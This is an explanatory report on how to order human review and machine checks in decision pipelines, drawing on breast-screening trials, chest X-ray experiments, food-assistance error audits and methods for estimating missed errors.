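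In the study that the FDA evaluated, 16 pathologists examined 527 images, 171 of which showed cancer. The software improved cancer detection by an average of 7.3 percent, according to CAP TODAY's *Paige Prostate software receives FDA approval* (2021). That result supports using the software, but it doesn't show whether pathologists would have done better or worse if they had seen its mark from the start.

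### When is a blind judgment worth the extra time?

The extra time is worthwhile when the machine makes enough errors and the reviewer would otherwise accept many of them. Suppose that, in the running example, an arbiter costs $10 per case and picks the right answer in 90 percent of disagreements. Settling 2,200 disagreements then costs $22,000 and leaves 370 errors. That is about $183 for each additional error prevented compared with the informed editor, who leaves 490, but only about $52 compared with the overly trusting editor, who leaves 790. If working without the draft also made each $5 review take 50 percent longer, these figures would rise to about $392 and $112.

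A more accurate machine can reverse the result.

| Machine's errors in 10,000 decisions | After the informed editor | After separate judgments and an arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 490 | 370 |
| 100 | 139 | 172 |

When the machine makes only 100 errors, the blind reviewer disagrees with it 1,570 times and is right in only 85 of those cases. Even an arbiter who settles 90 percent of these disagreements correctly adds more errors than they remove. A real arbiter might learn to side with such an accurate machine more often, but would have to be right in about 95 percent of disagreements to match the machine alone.

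An agency can vary the protocol by case. Fogliato and colleagues suggest choosing it according to the AI's confidence. Reviewers could judge blind when the AI is unsure and see its answer from the start when it is confident. For serious findings, the researchers also suggest asking reviewers to explain in writing why they disagree with a confident AI, or bringing in a second radiologist.

Reviewers may also be able to tell which cases need another opinion. When double-checking was optional, the Sydney nurses chose it for about a quarter of doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. More careful nurses may have been more likely to ask for a check, so the check itself may not explain the difference. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, so letting nurses choose used far less time than checking every dose.

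## Should a machine screen cases for the person, or check the person's decisions?

A machine that screens cases first saves the reviewer a lot of time, but no person sees the errors in the cases it clears. A machine that checks the person's decisions saves no time, but it can catch errors the person missed, provided someone acts on its warnings. Screening first therefore suits an agency with a long queue and a machine that rarely clears a case that contains an error, while checking afterward suits an agency with enough staff to read every case. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where clinics have used both arrangements at once.

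### Three layouts and what each one hides

In the first layout, the machine clears the cases that look safe and a person reads the rest. In the second, a person decides every case and the machine then sends back the decisions that look wrong. In the third, a person and the machine judge every case separately, and an arbiter settles their disagreements.

The agency in the running example can make its machine more or less cautious. On the earlier setting, the machine flags 1,250 of the 10,000 decisions and catches 800 of the 1,000 errors. On a more cautious setting, it flags 3,000 and catches 950. The first layout needs the cautious setting, because any error the machine passes goes out without further review. The other two use the earlier setting, because someone has to take a second look at every flagged decision.

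As before, the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors, wrongly flags 2 percent of correct decisions and costs $5 a decision, while the machine costs $0.10. The reviewer and the machine miss errors independently. Suppose that people in the second layout accept half of the machine's correct warnings, and that the arbiter in the third layout costs $10 a case and is right 80 percent of the time.

| Layout | Decisions a person reads | Cost | Errors that get through | Errors that never reach the last person |
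|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine clears, person reads the rest | 3,000 | $16,000 | 430 | 50 that the machine cleared |
| Person decides, machine sends back | 10,000, and 761 of them again | $54,805 | 240 | 80 that the machine didn't send back |
| Both judge, arbiter settles | 10,000, and 1,052 of them again | $61,520 | 168 | 80 that both passed |

Only the first layout releases errors that no human has seen. In the other two, a person has read and passed each of the 80 hidden errors, and nothing prompts anyone to look again.

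How well the second layout works depends on how readily people change a decision they have already made. If they accepted every correct warning, only 80 errors would get through. But the veterinary radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer changed only about 5 percent of the diagnoses that conflicted with it. At that rate, 384 errors would get through, hardly fewer than the 400 without the machine. This is a reason to send the machine's warnings to a colleague to arbitrate, since the colleague has no earlier decision to defend.

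A machine can also check cases before the person does, without approving any of them. Software teams commonly run automated tests on a proposed code change before a colleague reviews it. A change that fails goes back to its author, but one that passes still goes to the colleague, who can catch errors the tests missed. This saves the colleague little reading when most changes pass. The main benefit is that the colleague doesn't have to look for faults the tests reliably find.

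### How much better must the reviewer get?

In the first layout, the machine clears 7,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. The reviewer reads the other 3,000, of which 950 are wrong, so the prevalence of errors rises from 10 to 32 percent. If the reviewer had read everything and caught 60 percent of the errors, 400 would have remained. With the machine screening first, 50 errors get through whatever the reviewer does. To leave fewer than 400 in all, the reviewer can miss at most 349 of the 950, so they must catch more than about 63 percent.

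More generally, if the machine clears a share *u* of the errors, and the reviewer would catch a share *c* when reading everything, screening reduces errors when:

catch rate on the shorter queue > *c* / (1 − *u*)

If a reviewer working alone catches 60 percent of 1,000 errors, and a machine first clears 50 of those errors, the reviewer must catch about 63 percent of the rest (0.60/0.95) to break even. If the machine cleared 200, the reviewer would need to catch 75 percent. If it cleared 400, even a perfect reviewer would only break even. A reviewer who already catches more than 95 percent can't make up for even 50 cleared errors, so an agency with better reviewers should let a machine clear less.

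A gain of three percentage points seems achievable, since people miss fewer errors when errors are common, although the experiments on this mostly compared more extreme rates. The reviewer may need a larger gain if the cleared errors are ones they would have found easily. For example, the software might clear a draft that leaves out part of a claimant's testimony, when the judge who heard the testimony would have noticed the omission. If the reviewer would have caught all 50 of the cleared errors, a 60 percent average means they catch only 58 percent of the other 950, and they would have to improve by five points.

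Screening also saves $34,000, which the agency could spend on better review of the remaining cases. With 3,000 decisions instead of 10,000, a reviewer could spend more than three times as long on each. Or two people could read all 3,000, for a total of $31,000. If they missed errors independently, 202 errors would get through, fewer than in the second layout and at a much lower cost. If the second reader caught only 40 percent of what the first one missed, 278 would get through.

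The number of cleared errors can change without anyone noticing. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography software on past scans from Britain's National Health Service, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the software's thresholds needed recalibrating. In a benefits office, a similar shift could raise the number of cleared errors from 50 to 100 while the reviewer's queue looked much the same.

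### A tag before the radiologist and a warning after

In Germany's breast-screening program, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when 12 sites added AI to this process. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists.

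The software worked before and after the radiologist read each scan. Beforehand, it tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the list of scans to read. Afterward, if the radiologist passed a scan that the software rated as highly suspicious, it showed a warning and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could change the decision or keep it. For scans between these extremes, the software showed nothing.

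A woman was in the AI group if at least one radiologist used the software to read her scans. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6 percent. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The study also counted what happened when the radiologists and the software disagreed.

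| In the AI group | Scans | Recalls | Cancers found | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "normal", but sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 | 95 |
| Passed at first, but changed after a warning | 1,077 | 541 | 204 | 2.7 |
| All scans | 260,739 | 11,603 | 1,679 | 6.9 |

The software's warnings about radiologists' decisions were far more productive than radiologists' challenges to the software's decisions. The 204 cancers found after warnings amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the warnings could account for most of the estimated gain of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may overstate the software's benefit, because in more than half of the AI group only one of the two radiologists used it, and the other might have caught some of them.

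Radiologists rejected just over half of the 2,233 warnings they saw. We can learn whether they were right only by seeing whether cancers appear in later years.

Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others, though they might have read the tagged scans faster even without the tags. The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, radiologists would have had 56.7 percent less reading to do. The detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15 percent lower. This calculation excludes the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the tagged scans, along with 1,885 recalls of women without cancer. It assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans exactly as they did in the study, though a queue without easy cases might make them more alert or more tired.

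The comparison between the groups has a serious weakness because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the tagged scans with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so cancers were more common among the scans read without AI. The researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that gave more weight to comparable scans and readers.

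That adjustment changed the results much more than a minor correction would. In the raw figures, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. So the finding that AI didn't increase recalls depends on the adjustment. Several checks supported it, including a test on a pretend intervention that correctly showed almost no effect. But the research team included staff of Vara, the company that makes the software, and a randomized trial would not have needed such a large correction.

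### One reader for most scans, two for the riskiest

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

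Radiologists could see the AI's score from the start of the reading. For scans that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist chose to show them, which the instructions said to do at the end. The instructions also told radiologists to recall every woman whose scan was in the riskiest 1 percent, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

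| | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 37.4 | 38.3 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings per woman | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The Swedish radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and AI reduced their readings by 44.2 percent. The difference in recalls could be due to chance, and the false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups.

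A screening program can find more cancers without helping anyone if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The trial's main test was therefore the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's standard for showing AI support was not meaningfully worse, which allowed a rate up to 20 percent higher.

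ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 12 percent fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 against 93 in the comparison group. The plausible range runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the result doesn't show that AI support was better. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but the researchers present these counts only as description.

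Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet only 11 fewer appeared afterward. Because the trial assigned women to the groups at random, most of the extra cancers probably would not have been found within two years without AI. Some would have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused symptoms. This makes it harder to interpret the trial's finding that screening caught 80.5 percent of known cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without, since finding a harmless cancer raises that percentage as much as finding a dangerous one. However, most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade noninvasive cancers, which had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. PRAIM gives more cause for concern, because its AI group had 1.4 noninvasive cancers of all grades per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 in the control group.

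### What the breast-screening studies can't separate

Neither study shows whether AI helps more before the radiologist reads a scan or after. Each compared a package that used AI at both points with no AI. In MASAI, most scans also had half as many readers, and radiologists saw risk scores in advance and were told to recall nearly all of the riskiest cases. Any of these changes could have raised detection, and some may have lowered it. To isolate the effect of the order, researchers would have to give the same radiologists the same software and randomly decide, for each scan, whether its output appears before or after the reading.

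Neither study tested a machine that clears cases by itself. A radiologist looked at every scan, and one of the MASAI researchers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a larger British trial in which a specialist will also see every scan. That trial will involve nearly 700,000 women and test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most scans.

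Two other studies used the third layout. In Ng, Oberije and colleagues' *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023), AI acted as an extra reader after two radiologists and flagged scans for an arbiter. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, any scan above a set score went to a consensus conference, even if both radiologists had passed it. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist with AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, with 4 percent fewer recalls. AI alone found about 2 percent fewer cancers than two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance.

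*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study and finds a detection rate 13 percent higher with AI, but it advises against using the figure because the three trials tested different uses of AI. One replaced a reader with AI, one changed how many people read each scan, and one added AI to a single reader. An agency therefore can't use the average to choose among these layouts.

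### Why good advice didn't help

In another experiment, radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI that was more accurate than 78 percent of them. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) paid 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the image alone, the image with the AI's estimated probability of each disease, the image with the patient's clinical history, and the image with both. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

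Clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, so they could use information that the AI didn't have. Seeing the AI's estimates didn't improve their diagnoses overall, although they moved their answers toward those estimates. Diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was unsure. The AI also made uncertain radiologists more accurate and confident ones less accurate.

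Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two estimates as independent evidence. The second mistake is more damaging. Suppose disease and no disease seem equally likely until a shadow on an X-ray makes disease three times as likely as not, or 75 percent. If the AI bases its estimate on the same shadow and also reports 75 percent, the radiologist has learned almost nothing. But a radiologist who treats the report as separate evidence multiplies the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent, and may recommend treatment that the evidence doesn't justify. In the researchers' model, people who only give the AI too little weight still do better with it than without it, but people who count the same evidence twice can do worse than they would without the AI.

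The researchers then worked out who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most cases, the best choice was the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and rarely a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined that prediction with their own judgment, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI, so training could change the best choice.

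Dividing the cases can also make sense when the reviewer is an editor. Only 0.7 percent of the 7,000 decisions that the machine clears are wrong, which is below the earlier editor's break-even error rate of 1.6 percent. If the editor read those too, they would correct 30 errors and introduce about 70. Reading all 10,000 decisions leaves 490 errors, while reading only the other 3,000 leaves about 450, even if the shorter queue makes the editor no more careful.

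Differences in how the studies presented the AI's output may explain why these results seem to conflict with the gains in breast screening. Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability for every disease, even when the AI was unsure. PRAIM's software showed a tag or a warning only when it was confident, and the chest X-ray experiment also found a benefit in confident cases. PRAIM's warnings appeared only after the radiologist had judged the scan normal, so they could not influence the first reading. The studies also differed in how they established the correct diagnosis. A biopsy can confirm a cancer that every radiologist overlooked, but a panel of specialists reading the same X-ray may miss the same things as the people it is judging.

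### Which cases should people read first?

An agency that can't review every case can sensibly start with those where a minute of review prevents the most harm. The harm prevented per minute depends on how likely the case is to be wrong, how likely the reviewer is to fix it, how much harm the error would do, and how long the review takes. This applies the logic of the least-cost rule for ordering tests to cases. If errors are equally harmful and the reviewer fixes every one, a case with a 10 percent chance of error that takes 5 minutes should come before one with a 30 percent chance that takes 30 minutes. Reviewing cases of the first kind corrects an average of one error every 50 minutes, compared with one every 100 minutes for the second.

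From October 2027, states that get at least 6 percent of their food-assistance spending wrong will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits. In some states, experienced staff already check caseworkers' decisions before payment. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used federal audit records to simulate two ways of directing those checks. One is a risk score, which shows which cases are likely to contain an error but not where it is. The other is an AI flag, which points to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub.

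In the simulation's best-performing design, reviewers first check all the flagged cases, starting with the riskiest, and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk. This lowered the error rate below 6 percent in 26 of the 27 jurisdictions that had high error rates, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. In jurisdictions where both the combined design and risk scores alone reached that target, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

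Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. The simulation assumes that checking a flag takes a reviewer 5 minutes, that 80 percent of flags are correct, and that reviewers fix 80 percent of the errors behind them, so each corrected error takes about 8 minutes. Searching one part of a case without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time if there is an error. Each correction would then take 20 minutes even if every part searched contained an error, and 100 minutes if one in five did. Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions and found that the combination still took less time in most places, but nobody has yet shown that an AI tool can flag food-assistance errors this accurately.

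The simulation is more informative about the errors that flags can't reveal. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the file contains nothing for software to compare. In Massachusetts, reviewers who relied on flags alone ran out of errors to correct before the state reached the target. The combination also misses errors, because reviewers check only the flagged item in a flagged case. They would correct a flagged wage but miss an undisclosed job in the same case, while an unflagged case might get a full search. The audit records cover only households that received benefits, so the simulation can't measure whether any of these methods would prevent wrongful denials.

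In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic and are used to test language models. They found that about 42 percent of the translations they checked in each dataset were wrong. They then had a language model judge each translation as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and suggest a replacement for any it did not judge correct.

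Human review worked best when people saw the uncertain cases before those the model had labeled incorrect. The model had already suggested corrections for the incorrect ones, and many of those corrections were right. When a machine can edit, a person should start with the cases most likely to be wrong after its edits, which may not be those where it found the most faults.

| Review needed to make 90 percent of items correct | FOLIO | MALLS |
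|---|---|---|
| Original translations, random order | 76% | 76% |
| New machine translations, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Machine's corrections, prioritized order | 20% | 5% |

Only part of the saving comes from the order. In MALLS, replacing the original translations with new ones cut the work from 76 to 29 percent before anyone prioritized cases. The figures also hold only for a reviewer who corrects every error they see. A reviewer who corrected 60 percent of errors would raise FOLIO's accuracy to only 83 percent after reading the entire original version. Even the two experts who made the actual corrections initially disagreed about whether a translation was correct in 9 percent of FOLIO cases and 7 percent of MALLS cases.

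The model judged about half of the items in each collection correct, and more than 97 percent of those were right. A person who stopped before reaching them would miss the few errors they contained, just as nobody sees the 50 errors among the decisions the machine cleared. In a third collection, which was already correct, the model's changes introduced errors into up to 5 percent of the items. Brunello and colleagues advise testing the method on a small sample before using it on new data.

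### Appeals reach only the errors that someone contests

In an appeals process, claimants choose which cases get a last human review. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), the economist Steven Shavell argued that this can make appeals an inexpensive way to correct mistakes. People often know when a decision about them is wrong. If they appeal mainly in those cases, the appeals body can correct many errors without rereading every case.

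Suppose the reviewer in the running example reads all 10,000 decisions and leaves 400 errors, split evenly between 5,000 denials and 5,000 awards. If 40 percent of the 200 wrongly denied claimants appeal, along with 10 percent of those rightly denied, the appeals judges receive 560 cases. Eighty of these, or 14 percent, were wrongly denied, compared with 4 percent of all denials. Because claimants know their own cases, their choices about whether to appeal have, without any software, made errors more than three times as common in the judges' queue as among all denials.

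If the judges correct 60 of the 80 wrong denials they hear, 340 of the original errors remain. Only 20 of these are cases the judges saw and got wrong. Another 120 are wrong denials that nobody appealed, and 200 are wrong awards, which the winners have no reason to contest. The judges can also add errors. If they overturned 5 percent of the 480 correct denials they heard, they would create 24 more wrong awards that nobody would contest.

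Shavell's argument works best when the person harmed by an error can recognize it and has the means to appeal. A claimant may not know that the software missed a document, or may be too ill to pursue the case. Even people with strong reason to object let many errors stand. In the tennis matches described earlier, a camera could settle a challenge in seconds, yet almost three quarters of the wrong calls near the line stood. Players were allowed only a few unsuccessful challenges per set, so they had to save their challenges for calls they were sure were wrong. Claimants who face a long wait or a lawyer's bill also have to be selective about which decisions they appeal.

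An agency can fill these gaps by reviewing a random sample of uncontested decisions, as when Social Security staff examine some awards before payment. Making appeals judges more careful wouldn't help, because the missing cases never reach them. To find half of the 200 wrong awards in the example by random sampling, with reviewers who catch 60 percent of errors, the agency would have to read about 4,200 of the 5,000 awards. A machine that ranked the awards by risk could shorten that list, but again no person would see the errors in awards it ranked too low for review.

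## How can the right place be worked out and tested for a given pipeline?

An organization can find the right place for its reviewer by measuring how many errors each stage repairs and introduces, calculating how many errors each possible order would leave, and testing the best two orders on real decisions. The main difficulty is that the reviewer may repair and introduce errors at different rates after moving, so rates measured in one position can point to the wrong order.

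The procedure has five steps:

1. Save every decision as it enters and leaves each stage.
2. Have independent judges work out the right answer for a sample, including decisions that every stage passed.
3. Estimate each stage's repair and damage rates, with margins of error.
4. Calculate the remaining errors for each possible order.
5. Randomly assign new decisions to the best two orders, and let some skip the reviewer.

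*Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a*, which covers radiotherapy, tells each clinic to assess for itself how best to catch errors early. At the clinic that Riegel and colleagues describe, staff used to discuss one another's new cases at weekly meetings, after treatment had started, and the meetings rarely changed a patient's care. In 2012 the clinic began daily reviews before treatment planning, and found over time that 28 percent of cases needed some modification. The move makes sense, but the 28 percent figure doesn't measure whether the changes improved care, and no comparison group stayed with the old arrangement.

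### Recording changes and judging a sample

If an agency saves only the final version of each decision, it can't tell whether the reviewer corrected a wrong draft or approved a right one. Saving the version before each stage shows which happened and leaves far fewer decisions for judges to check. Suppose the machine edits first, the reviewer goes last, and the reviewer changes 267 of 10,000 decisions to award or deny a benefit. If judges find that 171 changes corrected an error and 96 introduced one, the reviewer reduced the number of errors by 75. The judges don't need to read the other 9,733 decisions to calculate this, because the reviewer left them unchanged.

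They do need to read some of those 9,733 to estimate the repair rate, because it also depends on how many wrong decisions the reviewer missed. Suppose they read a random 1,000 and find 21 wrong. That suggests the reviewer missed about 204 errors, though from sampling error alone the true number could be between about 120 and 290. The repair rate is then about 46 percent, with a range of 37 to 59 percent.

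The judges should not know what each stage decided, or they may lean toward its answer. They also make mistakes, which matter most when errors are rare. If they marked 1 percent of the correct decisions in that sample as errors, they would report about ten extra errors and raise the estimate of missed errors by nearly half. Having two people judge each decision separately, with a third to settle disagreements, would reduce these mistakes.

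### Planted errors

An agency can avoid some of this judging by planting errors it knows about. Many airports project stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of real baggage and record how many the screeners find. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught an average of 88 percent. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

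The 88 percent probably overstates how well the screeners would find real threats. Fifty-one of the airport's screeners rated a sample of 600 of these images and judged 34 percent unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them. The unrealistic share was 65 percent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those in bags. If the screeners had caught every unrealistic threat, their catch rate for the realistic ones would have been 82 percent (54 of every 66).

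Planting errors also changes the reviewer's job. Airports do it partly to make threats less rare and to give screeners regular feedback, both of which may improve detection. An agency that wants to measure its reviewer's normal performance therefore has to keep planted errors to a small share of decisions. In the running example, 3.8 percent of the decisions that reach a reviewer working after the machine are wrong. Measuring a repair rate near 60 percent to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 planted errors. Adding them to 10,000 decisions would raise the error rate to 7.2 percent, while spreading them over 40,000 would raise it to only 4.7 percent.

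The planted errors should resemble those that would reach the reviewer in that position. The agency would learn little about a reviewer who works after the machine by planting a wrong date that the machine always corrects. It should also plant difficult decisions that are known to be right, because it can't measure the damage rate from errors alone. It has to remove everything it planted before any of it affects a claimant.

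Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest making the test more realistic by preparing complete images of bags in advance and checking them for flaws. This works only where screeners can't see the actual bag. Similarly, an agency could invent a complete case file, but a judge who holds the hearings would know that no such claimant had appeared.

Imperfect planted errors can still be useful for comparisons. Screeners who find more of the projected threats also do better on a certification test, so the results can help rank screeners even if the 88 percent is too high. An agency could plant the same kinds of errors when its reviewer goes first and when they go last. Errors that are too easy will probably raise both repair rates, but a large gap between the two would still suggest that position matters.

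### Estimating errors that nobody found

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between the errors two checks caught to estimate how many errors both missed. As *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* explains, biologists use the method to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. If many do, the population is probably small. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

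The simplest version multiplies the two catches and divides by the overlap:

estimated total errors = (caught by first check × caught by second check) / caught by both

In the earlier example with checks that only flag, the machine caught 800 errors. The reviewer working alone would have caught 600, including 480 (60 percent) of the machine's 800. If the reviewer catches the same share of all errors, 600 is 60 percent of the total, so there are 1,000 errors. Together, the two checks would catch 920 different errors and miss 80.

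The estimate is wrong if the two checks tend to miss the same errors. The table applies the formula to the three reviewers from the section on added catch. Each would catch 600 errors alone, but they find different errors hard to catch.

| Reviewer's difficulties | Caught by both | Estimated total | Estimated errors left | Actual errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the machine's | 525 | 914 | 39 | 125 |
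| Unrelated to the machine's | 480 | 1,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Opposite to the machine's | 435 | 1,103 | 138 | 35 |

When the same errors are easy to catch in both checks, the catches overlap heavily, and the formula gives a low estimate of how many errors are left. The agency therefore gets the lowest estimate from the reviewer who leaves the most errors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say that software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, which leads to underestimates, and they propose a correction based on past experience.

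Another response is to use a model that assumes some errors are harder to find than others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends this and a formula called the jackknife estimator. For two checks, the simplest jackknife adds half of the errors that only one check found to the total number found. With the first reviewer in the table, it estimates that 175 errors are left, which is too many instead of too few. With the second, it estimates 220 when the true number is 80. An agency that knows only the overlap can't tell which formula to trust.

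Chance also makes the estimate less accurate, especially in small samples. Suppose a batch contains 100 errors and the same two checks independently catch 80 and 60 of them. The number caught by both will usually fall between 44 and 52. At 44, the formula estimates that 13 errors remain when 4 do. At 52, it estimates 4 when 12 remain. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that the estimates are sometimes extremely high or low, and Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer a range to a single figure. A range computed from the formula accounts for chance but not for correlated misses.

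The two checks also have to work without seeing each other's results. A reviewer who sees the machine's flags will agree with more of them, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Someone also has to remove the false alarms before counting. If the machine's 450 and the reviewer's 180 stayed in, with 9 in common, the estimate would be almost 2,000 errors.

### Running the same check twice

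A team whose pipeline repeats a check can use the drop in errors caught between the first check and the second to help decide where to place the final reviewer. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024) applied this idea in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, using data from a radiotherapy clinic where physicists check each patient's chart at the start and again in the first weekly check. Over 2,358 chart checks, the first check caught 8 dose calculation errors and the second caught 2 more.

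Suppose there were *N* errors and each check catches a share *c* of those that reach it. The first check catches *cN*, and the second catches *c*(1 − *c*)*N*. Dividing the second number by the first leaves 1 − *c*, so:

*c* = 1 − 2/8 = 75%

*N* = 8/0.75 ≈ 11

About one error, or 6 percent of the total (0.25 × 0.25), therefore got past both checks. A national panel of experts had estimated 2 percent for this type of error, and Kim and colleagues note that they had too few cases to rule out that figure.

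The calculation assumes that the check works equally well both times, but an agency deciding where to put a reviewer needs to find out whether it does. If the second check were only half as effective as the first, the same counts of 8 and 2 would mean that the first caught 50 percent of 16 errors and the second caught 25 percent of the remaining 8. Six errors would have escaped rather than one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that staff may repeat a check less rigorously. Errors that survive the first check may also be harder to find, which would also make the second check less effective.

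A second check that finds nothing is especially hard to interpret. At this clinic, the first check caught every recorded case of a wrong target dose, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the weekly check might no longer need to cover this error. But the record would look the same if physicists had stopped looking for it in the weekly check. Planting a few such errors there would help show whether physicists still look for them.

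The clinic's experience also shows why an agency should decide in advance how serious an error must be to count. The clinic's staff recorded every wrong outline on a scan, including some with no effect on treatment, so in its figures these errors were much more common and harder to catch than the national panel had estimated. An agency that counted misplaced commas alongside wrongful denials could conclude that its reviewer misses nearly all errors.

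### A measured rate can reverse the order

In the earlier comparison of two editors, putting the person last left 248 errors in 10,000 decisions and putting the machine last left 288, assuming the person did equally well in either position.

Suppose the agency measures the person's repair rate in both positions and finds that it is still 60 percent when they go first but only 45 percent when they go last. If the machine goes first, it still passes on 380 wrong decisions. The person now repairs 171 of them instead of 228, which leaves 209, and damages 96 right decisions as before, for a total of about 305 wrong decisions. The other order still leaves 288, because the person goes first and repairs at the 60 percent rate, so the machine should now go last.

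The new advantage is only 17 errors in 10,000 decisions, so a small mistake in one of the measured rates could reverse it again. Before paying for more precise measurements, the agency can calculate how much each rate alone would have to change for the orders to produce the same number of errors.

| Rate | Measured | Orders equal at |
|---|---|---|
| Person's repair rate when last | 45% | 49.5% |
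| Person's damage rate when last | 1% | 0.82% |
| Machine's repair rate when last | 80% | 76.5% |
| Machine's damage rate when last | 2% | 2.18% |

The damage rates must be measured much more precisely than the repair rates because they apply to more than 9,500 right decisions, while the repair rates apply to only a few hundred wrong ones. Distinguishing a damage rate of 2 percent from one of 2.18 percent would take about 48,000 right decisions, but the judges would need to read only the ones that the machine changed.

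### How many decisions does a test need?

The usual standard for a randomized test is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of reporting one when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates under the two arrangements, the number of decisions needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The squared difference in the denominator means that halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed.

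| Comparison | Expected difference | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Person's repair rate when first and when last | 60% against 45% | 170 wrong decisions in each position |
| Machine alone, or followed by the person | 380 against 305 errors | 9,300 in each group |
| The two orders, if the repair rate had not dropped | 248 against 288 errors | 25,600 in each group |
| The two orders after the drop | 305 against 288 errors | 156,000 in each group |

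An agency that makes 10,000 decisions a year would need 31 years for the last comparison. It could detect the drop in the repair rate much sooner, because it would find 170 wrong decisions in about 1,700 decisions with the reviewer first and about 4,500 with the reviewer last. But 170 are not enough to show that the order reverses. A repair rate of 45 percent would have a margin of error from about 37 to 52 percent, which includes the tie at 49.5 percent.

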